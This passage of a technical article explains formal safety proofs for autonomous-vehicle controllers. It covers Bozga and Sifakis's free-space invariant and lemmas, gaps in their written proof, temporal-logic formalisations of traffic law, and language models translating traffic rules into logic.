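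Proposition 1 describes the vehicle only at the ends of steps, so with one-second steps the car can exceed the speed limit in between. Suppose the car in the example starts at 60 km/h and always takes the greatest speed that C permits. In the first second it accelerates to 67 km/h. In the next it has to brake fully, which leaves it at 55 km/h, 5.5 m before the sign. It only has to reach 50 km/h by the end of the third second, so it brakes gently and passes the sign at 53 km/h. It then exceeds the limit for about 0.6 seconds, although every state at the end of a step satisfies the proposition.

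The excess is always smaller than the speed that full braking removes in one period. With Autoware's period of 0.03 seconds, that is less than 0.4 km/h.

### When to go

A vehicle that applies follow(p) with p at a yield sign will stop at the sign and stay there. Bozga and Sifakis therefore give each policy two phases. In the *caution phase*, the *ego vehicle* (the one being controlled) applies follow(p) with p at the sign or traffic light, so it can always stop before the junction. In the *progress phase*, it follows the next vehicle beyond the junction.

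A *clearance condition* determines when to switch. It is a condition on the *driving configuration*, which consists of the ego vehicle's state and the states of the obstacles, signals and arriving vehicles it can see. The policy records whether the condition has been met in a flag that starts as false and is never reset during the manoeuvre. The condition must therefore be strong enough to cover the whole crossing, but not so strong that it makes the vehicle excessively cautious, for example by stopping at a green light or at a yield sign when the main road is clear.

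Most clearance conditions depend on how long the ego vehicle will take to get across. The function *tt* (for travel time) predicts this by simulation. Starting from the current speed, it applies C repeatedly, adds up the distances, and counts periods until the vehicle has reached the chosen point. The simulation keeps the vehicle in front at its present position, so if that vehicle moves on, the ego vehicle may arrive sooner than predicted but not later.

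**Yield signs.** Let T be the predicted time for the ego vehicle to clear the critical stretch of road behind the sign. Let dₐ be the arriving vehicle's distance from the point where the routes meet, and Vₐ the speed limit on its road. The ego vehicle may go if

Vₐ × T + B(Vₐ) ≤ dₐ.

The arriving vehicle covers at most Vₐ × T in the meantime, so it still has room to stop. The formula uses the speed limit even if the arriving vehicle is driving more slowly, since it might speed up. (Drivers who break the limit are another matter.)

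A car standing at the sign has to cover 20 m, which takes 4 seconds at an acceleration of 2.5 m/s². If the main road has a limit of 50 km/h and its traffic also brakes at 3.4 m/s², the nearest arriving vehicle must be at least 84 m away. With a limit of 100 km/h, this distance rises to 225 m.

Bozga and Sifakis use the same condition for crossing a main road and for joining one, but the two manoeuvres affect the arriving vehicle differently. When the ego vehicle crosses, it is out of the way before the arriving vehicle needs to brake. When it joins, it is still ahead and may be going more slowly, so the arriving vehicle may have to slow down, and the condition guarantees only that it can.

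**Lane changes.** The vehicle behind in the target lane must be able to stop before it reaches the ego vehicle's position, even from the speed limit. The ego vehicle must be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead in that lane. And neither neighbour in the ego vehicle's present lane may be changing lanes, which the policy assumes they would signal with their indicators. (This last requirement appears in Bozga and Sifakis's explanation but not in the program they give for the policy.)

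On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, a car changing lanes at 80 km/h needs 73 m ahead of it and 113 m behind it, a gap of about 186 m. Dense motorway traffic would rarely leave such a gap. The rule treats the vehicle in front as able to stop instantly, an assumption that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected for RSS.

**Traffic lights.** The ego vehicle must not enter on red, and it must be out of the junction before any crossing traffic gets a green light. It cannot know when a green light will change, so it assumes the worst, that the light turns yellow immediately after the decision. The vehicle needs to know how long yellow lasts and how long all the lights then stay red before another direction turns green. It may go if the light is green and these conditions hold:

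- It will reach the light within the yellow time.
- It will leave the junction within the yellow time plus the all-red time.
- The junction is empty, apart from vehicles standing at their own entries.

Suppose yellow lasts 3 seconds, all-red lasts 2 seconds, the junction is 20 m long, and the car is driving at a steady 50 km/h. When the light turns yellow, the car can reach it before red from up to 41.7 m away and clear the junction before all-red ends from up to 49.4 m away. It can therefore commit to crossing at 41.7 m. It can still stop if it starts braking about 28 m from the light, so it never has to slow down for a green light.

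If yellow lasted only 2 seconds, the car could not commit to crossing until it was 27.8 m from the stop line, and by then it would already be braking for a green light. To avoid this, yellow must last at least v/2b, about 2.04 seconds here, plus one decision period. Whoever programs the lights sets the yellow time, so the engineer who designs the controller cannot choose it.

At an all-way stop, every entry has a stop sign, and vehicles leave in the order they stopped. The ego vehicle drives up to the sign and stops. It may then go if every other vehicle at the junction is standing at its own entry and stopped after the ego vehicle.

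Bozga and Sifakis assume that no two vehicles stop at exactly the same moment. If two did, neither would have stopped first, and both would wait forever. A fixed order of priority among the entries would settle such ties.

### Rules about the past

When two cars are waiting at the stop lines of an empty junction, whose turn it is depends on which car stopped first, and this cannot be determined from their positions and speeds. The induction uses only the present state and the next one, so the state must contain whatever the rule needs from the past. Bozga and Sifakis add a variable that records when each vehicle stopped. The clearance flag has a similar purpose.

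Overtaking raises the same problem. The German traffic code requires an overtaking driver not to endanger following traffic when moving out and not to obstruct the overtaken vehicle when moving back. Rizaldi marks four moments in the manoeuvre: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in the right lane. The car may be in the same place at the same speed both times it touches the divider, but its duty is to following traffic the first time and to the overtaken vehicle the second. The state for this rule therefore needs a variable for the phase of the manoeuvre.

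Temporal logic can also express such rules. It extends ordinary logic with operators about time, such as "always" and "at some later time". In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues wrote rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic, which can attach time limits to these operators. Their version includes the past operators "previously", which refers to the preceding state, and "once", which refers to some earlier state within a given interval.

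The rule on safe distance needs both "once" and "previously". If another car cuts in, the ego vehicle is suddenly too close through no fault of its own, so the rule gives it a fixed time to restore the gap. The formula requires a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane unless that vehicle began cutting in within that time. It expresses this start as a moment, once within that time, when the vehicle was cutting in and previously was not.

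An engineer can use this rule in an induction by replacing the past operators with a clock that restarts whenever a cut-in begins. The condition is then that either the gap is safe or the clock is still within the permitted time. This condition is not yet inductive, because the clock may run out while the gap is still too short. The engineer can strengthen it to require that the ego vehicle can still restore the gap in the time left, which depends partly on what the other driver does.

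A more recent logic can also refer to earlier positions. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide a motorway into a grid of cells and let a formula name the cell a vehicle currently occupies. Later parts of the formula can refer to that cell after the vehicle has left it. For example, a formula can express that a car is parked by naming its current cell and requiring the car to be there at all later times. They provide algorithms that search the possible movements on the grid, and recommend these algorithms for work done in advance, such as generating test cases. The grid doesn't represent braking distances, so the logic is better suited to choosing manoeuvres than to controlling speed.

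### Exceptions, vague words and conflicting duties

Planners have traditionally represented speed limits and traffic lights as obstacles in space and time. A red light, for example, is an obstacle that disappears when the light turns green. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), this works for static rules but does not scale to rules that involve several road users. Bozga and Sifakis's clearance conditions handle some of those, but many traffic rules are harder to express as such conditions.

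Many rules have exceptions. A Chinese rule quoted in *μDrive* (2024) lets vehicles proceed on green but adds that turning vehicles must not obstruct pedestrians or vehicles going straight. In one of the paper's simulated scenarios, the open-source driving system Apollo broke this rule by failing to yield, which led to an accident. With *μDrive*'s intervention, Apollo yielded.

Bozga and Sifakis's proof for their traffic-light policy assumes that two vehicles with conflicting routes never both have a green or yellow light. The policy therefore does not cover a car turning across oncoming traffic when both directions have a green light, as they often do. An engineer could add the yield condition for oncoming vehicles to the traffic-light condition, but would then need to extend the proof.

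An exception that the law spells out only makes the formula longer. German motorway law forbids driving faster than the traffic in the lane to the left. Maierhofer and colleagues list three exceptions, one of which allows a car to pass a queue on its left at a "slightly higher" speed. The formula joins the exceptions with "or", and it can be evaluated in any state once someone has chosen a numerical limit for "slightly higher".

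Vague words of this kind are common. Maierhofer and colleagues observe that laws stay imprecise because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings and can apply a precise rule. Their method therefore begins by combining statutes and court decisions into a more precise statement in ordinary language, which lawyers can check before anyone translates it into logic.

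Rizaldi had to make several such decisions for the overtaking rule. A following driver counts as "endangered" if the ego vehicle leaves less than the safe distance. "As soon as possible" means as soon as there is a safe distance to the overtaken vehicle. Legal experts put a "sufficient" side clearance at 1 m. Each choice is reasonable, but a court could choose differently. A proof that a vehicle always keeps 1 m away from cyclists, for instance, would not settle whether 1 m is legally enough.

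Some expectations of drivers are unwritten. In *Formal methods to comply with rules*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) count informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving among the rules of the road. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) distinguish such expectations from written law. Engineers can largely test compliance with written law, but courtesy and predictability are harder to specify formally, and a vehicle that ignores them also creates hazards.

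Rules can also conflict when one of them requires the car to keep moving. A car that has entered a junction, for example, must get out before the lights change, so braking there can violate the condition under which it entered. Speed limits and stopping distances do not conflict with each other, because braking harder never violates any of them. A car can satisfy any number of them together by obeying the strictest, as with several neighbours in RSS.

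Motorway law contains several duties of this type. Maierhofer and colleagues formalise rules against stopping, braking abruptly without reason, and driving slowly enough to impede traffic. They include justifications in the rules to prevent conflicts with safety. A car may brake hard if its safe distance is violated, for example, and it may stop in congestion or behind a standing vehicle. But no list of justifications is likely to be complete. A car that stops for a fallen tree breaks the rule as written, unless the programmer counts the tree as a vehicle.

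The usual remedy is to rank the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this approach, known as a *rulebook*. If a planner cannot satisfy every rule, it breaks a lower-ranked one to keep a higher-ranked one, for instance by crossing a line to avoid an obstacle. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of ranking clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane.

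Ranking the rules changes what an induction has to prove. If two rules sometimes leave no permitted decision, their conjunction is not control invariant, and no controller can preserve it. The engineer can still prove that the highest-ranked condition is inductive and let the controller use the other rules to choose among the decisions that preserve it, but the guarantee then covers only that condition. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety, mobility and the traffic code are compatible in most ordinary situations, so the loss may be small in everyday driving. However, a guarantee would be most useful in the exceptional situations.

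### Writing the law in logic

A temporal-logic formula such as "always, if the car is merging, the gap behind it is safe" relies on definitions of basic statements like "the car is merging". The main formalisations differ in these definitions.

Maierhofer and colleagues define them mathematically in terms of the positions, speeds and lanes of vehicles. A program evaluates the definitions on recorded traffic, and a monitor then checks the formulas. They applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. This is a practical way to check many rules, but it does not prove that the program implements the definitions correctly.

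Rizaldi also writes the overtaking rules in temporal logic, but defines the basic statements in Isabelle/HOL, the theorem prover he and his colleagues used for the safe-distance checker. Its higher-order logic (HOL) can express geometry and real analysis. To determine whether a car touches a lane divider, a program has to test whether two line segments intersect. Rizaldi proves that his test is correct in every case, including parallel and overlapping segments.

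The approach is laborious and loses some generality. The proof for that one test takes pages, and the lane model allows a 90-degree bend only if one splits the lane into parts with their own coordinates. His three formulas for overtaking also leave out the 1 m side clearance.

Both approaches check a sequence of states after the vehicle, or its planner, has produced it. A formula in temporal logic is a requirement, and using it in an inductive proof requires a condition on the state that implies the formula and that the controller can preserve. For a speed limit, the legal rule is "always v ≤ V", while the inductive condition is B(v) ≤ d + B(V), which uses braking distances that are not part of the legal rule. Maierhofer and colleagues come close to this condition when they require the ego vehicle to keep to a speed at which it can react comfortably to traffic regulations ahead.

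Manas and colleagues report that encoding an entire traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a subset, such as highway driving or basic junctions. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that experts have to write the formulas by hand and revise them whenever the law changes. Speed limits and other details also vary between countries and between cities.

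Several groups now use large language models for the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The prompt has the model identify who must do what and then describe the scene that the rule presupposes before writing the code.

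The scene matters because a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake does not mention that the line separates two directions of traffic. Human readers infer this, but a logic program has to include it explicitly. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 got 75% of the rules right, compared with 60% when it translated from examples of ordinary rules and their code. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may do better. But a proof based on a mistranslated rule proves the wrong property, so somebody still has to check every rule.

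Jian and colleagues work on a different part of the problem, finding the rules that apply. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and trained a small language model to match each provision to the traffic situations it concerns, using a catalogue of 227 features such as "T-intersection". The model found 95% of the applicable features, and 76% of the features it chose were correct. Without this training, the same model found just as many, but only 19% of its choices were correct, partly because it tended to connect any mention of traffic lights with junctions and crosswalks. A vehicle could break the law if it misses a rule, or stop where it should not if it applies the wrong one.

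In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue for stating traffic rules explicitly in one central place. They write that many rules are currently implicit in fragments scattered across a vehicle's software, which makes it hard to establish which rules the vehicle follows. They want formal methods to ensure compliance, and maintain that a vehicle can fully control its own compliance unless other road users break the rules.

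The result of checking a rule can depend on how a program checks it, even if the rule is written correctly. Many monitors sample a recording at regular intervals, and Rizaldi cites a case in which shifting the sampling times changes whether a property holds. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) avoids regular sampling by calculating from one action to the next. In its example, a car at 5 m/s must choose between two lanes and always stay more than two seconds from a collision. The left lane passes because the car ahead is also doing 5 m/s, so the gap stays constant. The right lane fails because the car ahead is doing 2 m/s, and the 5.5 m gap would close in 1.8 seconds.

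*MakSafe* forecasts a single future for each of the other vehicles, in which that vehicle keeps its present acceleration. Under this forecast, a car 1 m behind another at the same speed would pass the two-second rule, because neither is predicted to brake. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only under this forecast. An inductive proof has to cover every step the other vehicles might take. Bozga and Sifakis do this by assuming that those vehicles all obey the policies described above.

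## The proof for a whole system of vehicles

The yield condition protects a car joining a main road from one car arriving on it. In traffic, the arriving car has its own controller, more cars follow behind both, and all of them decide at the same time. Bozga and Sifakis (2024) prove in Theorem 1 that if every vehicle starts in a safe situation, the vehicles never collide or break the traffic rules built into the model. The theorem holds for any number of vehicles and any map that meets certain assumptions, but it requires every vehicle to follow the policies described above, which real road users may not do.

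Bozga and Sifakis give each vehicle a stretch of its own route, its *free space*. They prove that each vehicle stays inside its free space and that no two free spaces overlap. The condition to preserve then concerns one vehicle and its immediate surroundings, and the system has one copy of it for each vehicle. They call this kind of safety *compositional*. This avoids needing an invariant that relates every vehicle's position and speed to every other's, which would be very hard to find.

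### The map and the three types of configuration

The map is again a directed graph whose edges are stretches of road. A position is a distance along an edge, and a route is a chain of edges. The map also shows which positions belong to the same junction.

At every step, each vehicle receives its driving configuration. For each road that joins or crosses the vehicle's route, the configuration includes only the nearest arriving vehicle. If the ego vehicle sees no vehicle arriving on a road, the model places an imaginary one at the limit of visibility, driving towards the junction at the speed limit. It places another at the furthest point the ego vehicle can see ahead. Because of this caution, the car in the earlier yield example would never pull away from a standstill if a hedge limited its view to 70 m, since it needs 84 m of clear main road.

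There are three types of configuration:

- In a *road* configuration, the vehicle has no junction to deal with and follows the vehicle ahead. A car on a main road keeps this type when it passes a side road with a yield sign.
- In a *merging* configuration, the vehicle's route joins a road with higher priority or moves into another lane. Overtaking consists of two such moves.
- In a *crossing* configuration, the vehicle's route crosses other traffic at a traffic light, a yield sign or an all-way stop.

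Each type has its own policy. The proof must show that each policy is safe and that switching between policies is safe too.

### Free space and safe states

Under every policy, the vehicle follows the position of its *lead obstacle*. This is the sign or light that protects the junction in the caution phase, the next vehicle beyond the junction in the progress phase, and the vehicle ahead in a road configuration.

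Write p for the vehicle's position, v for its speed and V for the speed limit where it is. Its *limit position* π is the nearest of these points:

- the position of the lead obstacle;
- p + B(V), the point where the vehicle would stop if it braked from the speed limit;
- for each speed sign before the lead obstacle, the position of the sign plus the braking distance from the speed it allows.

The free space is the part of the route from p to π. On an empty road with a limit of 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² has 28.4 m of free space, however far it can see. The cap of B(V) turns the speed limit into a limit on distance, and it also stops a car on the main road from claiming a merging point long before it gets there.

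A configuration is *safe* if it meets two conditions. The first, I₁, is the braking invariant:

p + B(v) ≤ π.

The second, I₂, concerns junctions and is always true in a road configuration. In a merging or crossing configuration, it requires one of two things. Either the vehicle is in its caution phase and has not passed the sign or light, or its lead obstacle lies beyond the critical stretch of road and an extra condition holds:

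| Configuration | Extra condition in the progress phase |
|---|---|
| Yield sign, merging or crossing | V × T + B(V) ≤ d, where T is the time the ego vehicle still needs to clear the critical stretch, d is the arriving vehicle's distance from the meeting point, and V is the speed limit on its road |
| Traffic light | The ego vehicle will reach the light before it turns red (if it has not passed it already) and leave the junction before any crossing direction turns green. Any other vehicle at the junction is standing at its own entry. |
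| All-way stop | Any other vehicle at the junction is standing at its own entry and stopped later than the ego vehicle |

These are the clearance conditions again, except that a policy checks its clearance condition only until it passes, while I₂ must remain true at every step until the manoeuvre ends. The proposed inductive invariant is that the state of the whole system is safe, meaning that every vehicle's configuration is safe.

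### Two cars at a merge

A car stands at a yield sign 20 m before the point where its road joins a main road. Both roads have a limit of 50 km/h. A second car is driving along the main road at the limit. Both cars accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², brake at 3.4 m/s² and decide every 0.1 seconds. No other traffic is in sight.

While the joining car waits, its lead obstacle is the sign, so it has no free space. It pulls away once the clearance condition holds, when the main-road car is 90 m from the merging point. The table gives each car's free space as a range in metres from the merging point, with negative numbers for positions before it. Each range starts at the car's own position.

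| Time since pulling away | Joining car | Main-road car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s before | none (at −20) | −91.4 to −63.0 |
| 0 s | −20 to 8.4 | −90 to −61.6 |
| 2 s | −15 to 13.4 | −62.2 to −33.9 |
| 4 s | 0 to 28.4 | −34.4 to −6.1 |
| 5 s | 11.3 to 39.6 | −20.6 to 7.8 |

The joining car claims the merging point as soon as it pulls away, four seconds before it gets there. The main-road car claims the point only when it is 28.4 m away, at about 4.4 seconds, after the joining car has passed. The joining car then becomes the main-road car's lead obstacle. The gap between them shrinks to 31.4 m before the joining car reaches 50 km/h, so the main-road car never has to brake.

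### The seven lemmas

By Lemma 1, in a safe state every vehicle is within its speed limit and no two free spaces overlap. The speed claim follows from the definitions. I₁ gives p + B(v) ≤ π, and π is at most p + B(V), so B(v) ≤ B(V) and therefore v ≤ V.

When one car is behind another on the same road, their free spaces cannot overlap, because the rear car's free space ends at or before the nearest vehicle ahead. For cars whose routes meet at a junction, the proof uses I₂. At a merge, a joining car in its caution phase has no free space beyond the sign. When the joining car is in its progress phase, the extra condition implies d ≥ B(V). The main-road car's free space is at most B(V) long, so it ends at or before the merging point. At an all-way stop, two free spaces could overlap only if each car had stopped before the other, which is impossible.

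Lemma 2 covers a vehicle whose configuration keeps its type from one state to the next. It states that a safe configuration remains safe if the step is *non-intrusive* and every vehicle is within the speed limit before and after it. A step is non-intrusive for a vehicle if its lead obstacle does not move closer along the route, or if the distance to the new lead obstacle is at least what the vehicle needs to stop from the speed limit. On a 50 km/h road, a car that cuts in 10 m ahead makes the step intrusive, but one that joins 40 m ahead does not.

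The part about I₁ follows from Proposition 1, the guarantee for the follow policy. For I₂, the vehicle may still be waiting, may just have received clearance, or may already be in its progress phase. If it is still waiting, it can stop at the sign and so has not passed it. In the progress phase at a yield sign, the predicted time T falls by at least Δt in each step, while the arriving vehicle comes closer by at most VΔt. Writing T′ and d′ for the new values,

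V × T′ + B(V) ≤ V × T − VΔt + B(V) ≤ d − VΔt ≤ d′.

The condition therefore holds again. In the example, T falls from 4 seconds to 2 while the main-road car covers 27.8 m, so both sides of the inequality fall by the same amount and the 6 m margin remains.

Lemma 3 covers the case where the configuration changes type. A car approaching a junction switches from a road configuration to a merging or crossing one when the sign or light comes into view. Until then it was able to stop behind a real or imaginary vehicle that was itself before the sign, so it enters its caution phase with the sign still ahead, as I₂ requires. A car leaving a junction returns to a road configuration, where I₂ imposes no condition.

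Lemma 4 shows that a vehicle's limit position never moves back if its configuration is safe and the step is non-intrusive. The free space can shrink as the vehicle drives through it, but the vehicle never loses road it has already received. The remaining lemmas and the theorem do not use this result, although it corresponds to a central requirement of an earlier design with a coordinator.

Lemma 5 shows that no two vehicles collide during a step that starts from a safe state. Each vehicle moves only within its own free space during the step, and free spaces do not overlap.

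Lemmas 2 and 3 assumed that the step was non-intrusive, and Lemma 6 proves that every step from a safe state is. The proof goes through everything that could suddenly appear close ahead. A sign cannot, because the vehicle would already have seen it. The imaginary vehicle at the limit of visibility cannot move closer if visibility does not shrink. Real vehicles do not reverse. The remaining case is a vehicle entering from another road, as the joining car does. In the last step before the joining car reaches the merging point, its own I₂ requires the main-road car to be at least 1.4 + 28.4 = 29.8 m away. The main-road car covers at most 1.4 m in that step, so it still has its full stopping distance when the joining car appears in front of it.

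The proof of one car's guarantee thus relies on the other car's guarantee. It uses the joining car's condition in the present state to establish the main-road car's condition in the next state, so the reasoning is not circular.

Lemma 7 shows that if a state is safe, the next state is also safe. All vehicles stay within their speed limits in the next state by Proposition 1, the step is non-intrusive for all of them by Lemma 6, and every new configuration is safe by Lemmas 2 and 3. Theorem 1 follows by induction. Every state is safe by Lemma 7 and free of speeding by Lemma 1, and no collision happens between states by Lemma 5.

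### The four assumptions

Bozga and Sifakis list four assumptions, which they call mild. Their proofs use them in these places:

| Assumption | Lemmas that use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary road separates merging points, crossing points and junctions, so a vehicle has at most one of them in view ahead, and none lies on an arriving road within view except at the same junction | 2, 3 and 6 |
| 2. The furthest point a vehicle can see ahead never moves back, its view along joining roads never gets shorter, and a vehicle at the entry to a junction sees all of it | 6 |
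| 3. Speed signs are well separated, and speed limits never rise on the way to a junction or other critical stretch | 2 |
| 4. The period Δt is short enough that vΔt ≤ B(v) for every speed v from the lowest speed limit upwards | 5 |

The first assumption rules out many city streets. If a driveway opens onto the main road 40 m before the merging point, a car could come out of it while the joining car is pulling away, at less than half the distance the clearance condition requires. The second assumption can fail whenever a lorry or a bend blocks the view.

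The third is necessary because the yield condition uses the speed limit at the arriving vehicle's current position. Suppose the arriving vehicle is 90 m from the merging point, and a sign 10 m ahead of it raises the limit from 50 to 100 km/h. If the vehicle accelerates at 2.5 m/s² from the sign, it covers 69 m in the four seconds the joining car needs and reaches almost 80 km/h. It is then 21 m from the merging point and needs 72 m to stop. Limits often rise at the edge of a town, where side roads are common. Using the highest limit between the arriving vehicle and the merging point would fix this condition.

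The fourth assumption comes from the cap on free space. A car driving at the speed limit V covers VΔt in a step, and its free space may be only B(V) long. To remain inside, it needs VΔt ≤ B(V). With B(V) = V²/2b, dividing by V gives

Δt ≤ V/2b.

The bound is tightest at the lowest speed limit on the map. Bozga and Sifakis take this limit to be 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s, and assume braking of 3.4 m/s², which gives a bound of 1.39/6.8 = 0.204 seconds. They round this down to 200 ms. In a 200 ms step, a car at 5 km/h moves 27.8 cm and has 28.4 cm of free space.

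Autoware's period of 0.03 seconds is well within this bound. The one-second period in Bozga and Sifakis's speed-limit example exceeds it, and would be acceptable only on a map where every speed limit is at least about 24.5 km/h. Better brakes make the bound stricter, because a car that stops in a shorter distance has less free space. With braking of 8 m/s², the period must be at most 0.087 seconds.

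### Gaps in the written proof

In the proof of Lemma 2, Bozga and Sifakis twice write that "we can check" that the extra condition holds in the next state, without showing the check. The calculation above supplies one of these checks, the one for the progress phase, in the case of yield signs, but it depends on T falling by at least Δt in each step. They justify this decrease by saying that the trip can only get shorter when the vehicle ahead moves forward. This requires that extra room never makes the vehicle arrive later, which they do not derive from their requirements on the speed control function.

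The other is the moment of clearance, where the check can fail. In the program as written, the ego vehicle tests the clearance condition but still follows the sign in that period, and pulls away one period later. Suppose the main-road car is exactly 84 m away when the test passes. The ego vehicle stays where it is for 0.1 seconds while the main-road car comes 1.4 m closer. When the ego vehicle reaches the merging point, the main-road car is 27 m away and needs 28.4 m to stop.

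The two cars don't collide, because the joining car is moving off at 10 m/s. But the main-road car no longer satisfies I₁, so the speed control function is undefined for it and the induction cannot continue. Adding one period to the predicted time in the clearance test fixes the proof. A car that arrives at the junction without having to slow for the sign doesn't need the correction, because it moves the same way in that period whether it follows the sign or the next vehicle.

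The definition of a merging configuration causes a more serious problem. It requires the yield sign to be ahead of the vehicle, and in the proof of Lemma 3 the configuration changes back to road when the vehicle passes the sign. The joining car is then still 20 m before the merging point, but I₂ no longer constrains it. Consider a state with the joining car 10 m before the merging point and the main-road car 15 m before it, both in road configurations with 28.4 m of free space. Both cars satisfy I₁ and I₂, so the state counts as safe, but both free spaces contain the merging point, which contradicts Lemma 1.

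Bozga and Sifakis probably intend the merging or crossing configuration to last until the vehicle has left the critical stretch. The traffic-light condition makes sense only on that reading, because part of it applies only to vehicles that have not yet passed the light. If so, the extra condition applies for the whole 20 m, and this step of the proof holds.

Bozga and Sifakis give a policy for lane changes and count overtaking among the operations their method covers, but their table of extra conditions has no row for lane changes. I₂ could not apply as written either, because it refers to a sign or light, and a lane change has neither.

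A new row would not be enough. For a lane change, the policy requires only enough room to stop from the present speed behind the vehicle ahead in the new lane, which was 73 m in the earlier example. A non-intrusive step requires enough room to stop from the speed limit, or 113 m. If the vehicle in the new lane is 80 m ahead, the policy permits the change, but the step is intrusive, so Lemmas 2 to 4 do not apply.

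The policy also leaves out a dangerous case, in which two cars travel side by side in the outer lanes of a three-lane road and the middle lane is empty. Each car checks for vehicles in the middle lane and directly ahead and behind in its own lane, but not for the car in the far lane, so both may move into the middle lane in the same step. Theorem 1 therefore covers yield signs, traffic lights, all-way stops and driving in lane, but not yet overtaking.

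Vehicles in the model are points on lines. If each point marks a car's front bumper, a follower may legally stop with its front bumper level with the leader's, which is one car length too far forward. To correct this, an engineer can measure the gap to the leader's rear and lengthen the critical stretch by one car length. If the joining car is 4.5 m long, it then needs 4.4 seconds instead of 4, and the main road must be clear for 90 m instead of 84 m.

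Width is harder to add because a car halfway between two lanes occupies both, and a cyclist beside a car is on no part of that car's route. Bozga and Sifakis list two-dimensional maps, U-turns, parking and an implementation tested in simulation as future work.

### Checking the proof by machine

The proof of Theorem 1 is a written argument, and no machine-checked version or extension of it appears to have been published. In later work, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) test eight existing open autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*.

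Machine-checked proofs of collision avoidance exist for smaller systems. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) verifies a controller for two vehicles on a single line in discrete time. The ego vehicle accelerates fully until that is no longer safe, then brakes fully. The model has no junctions, signs or third vehicle, so nothing in it corresponds to I₂.

A proof from computer hardware shows how much work a larger system can involve. In a computer with several processors, each may keep its own copy of the same data, and a protocol must prevent two of them from changing it at once. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024) proves this property for one such protocol in Isabelle. The property was not inductive on its own, so the proof uses a stronger invariant with 796 parts. The protocol has 68 kinds of step, which makes more than 54,000 combinations of part and step. Automatic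 tools handled most of them. The researchers had to revise the invariant many times, because proving one part often required another that they had not yet written down.

Bozga and Sifakis's invariant has only two parts, but the second has a different form for each kind of junction, and the gaps described above are of the same kind. A theorem prover would require the missing steps where the proof says "we can check". Formalising the proof would show whether small repairs are enough or whether I₂ needs further conditions.

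### The earlier design with a coordinator

The idea of free space comes from an earlier design, described in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022), in which a central program assigns free space instead of each vehicle working out its own. This program, the Runtime, tracks every vehicle's position, speed and route. In each cycle, it sends each vehicle the length f of its free space. The vehicle then chooses a speed, moves, and reports its new state to the Runtime for the next cycle.

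The proof rests on two *assume-guarantee contracts*, each of which states how a component will behave if its surroundings behave as assumed. The vehicle assumes that B(v) ≤ f at the start of the cycle. It guarantees that the distance δ it covers plus the stopping distance from its new speed v′ is at most f. The Runtime assumes that vehicles have stayed inside their free spaces and that these do not overlap. It guarantees that the new free spaces do not overlap and that each new length f′ is at least f − δ, so that no vehicle loses road it already had.

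In the inductive step, the vehicle's guarantee gives B(v′) ≤ f − δ and the Runtime's gives f − δ ≤ f′, so B(v′) ≤ f′ at the start of the next cycle. For example, a car with 40 m of free space that moves 7 m must be able to stop in the remaining 33 m. The Runtime can increase that distance but not reduce it.

This proof is much shorter because one program allocates all the road. The Runtime takes over the role of I₂ and Lemma 6 in the 2024 proof, and it must find free spaces that meet its contract. Bozga and Sifakis derive these free spaces from the traffic rules. The rule that a car must be able to stop at a stop sign becomes a rule that its limit position may not lie beyond the sign. A speed limit V becomes a rule that the limit position may lie at most B(V) ahead. The vehicle needs no information about these rules, since it obeys them by staying in its free space.

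They prove that free spaces chosen in this way satisfy the Runtime's contract for following distances, all-way stops, priority at merging points and speed limits. The proof does not cover traffic lights, which need further assumptions about how the lights and the crossing vehicles behave. It requires each stretch of road before a stop sign or merging point to be long enough for a vehicle travelling at that stretch's speed limit to stop, which means at least 28.4 m for a limit of 50 km/h.

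The coordinated design is safe for any period Δt, while the 2024 design needs 200 ms or less, because the coordinated design's vehicle contract counts the distance covered in each cycle as part of the car's free space. This makes the car slower. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, free space is at most 28.4 m, so a car that holds a steady speed v must satisfy vΔt + B(v) ≤ 28.4 m. Its highest steady speed is 39 km/h with a period of one second and just under 49 km/h with a period of 0.1 seconds. In the 2024 design, the car chooses its speed from the positions of signs and vehicles, and free space appears only in the proof. The car can drive at the full 50 km/h, but the proof needs assumption 4 to show that it stays inside its free space.

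The Runtime can also prevent some traffic jams, which can happen even when every vehicle obeys the rules. For example, cars in a roundabout can each wait for the one ahead to move while everybody else waits to enter. Bozga and Sifakis show that at least one vehicle is always moving if every vehicle moves when it has a certain minimum of free space, and if the Runtime can always find that much space for one vehicle when all have stopped.

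To meet the second condition, the Runtime limits the number of vehicles on every circuit of roads where they could block one another. In a circuit with four junctions, 10 m of road between each junction and the next, and a minimum free space of 5 m, one vehicle can block each junction and two can fill each stretch of road. Twelve vehicles can therefore block the circuit, so the Runtime must keep the number below twelve. Even then, the theorem does not rule out a particular car waiting forever while others drive past.

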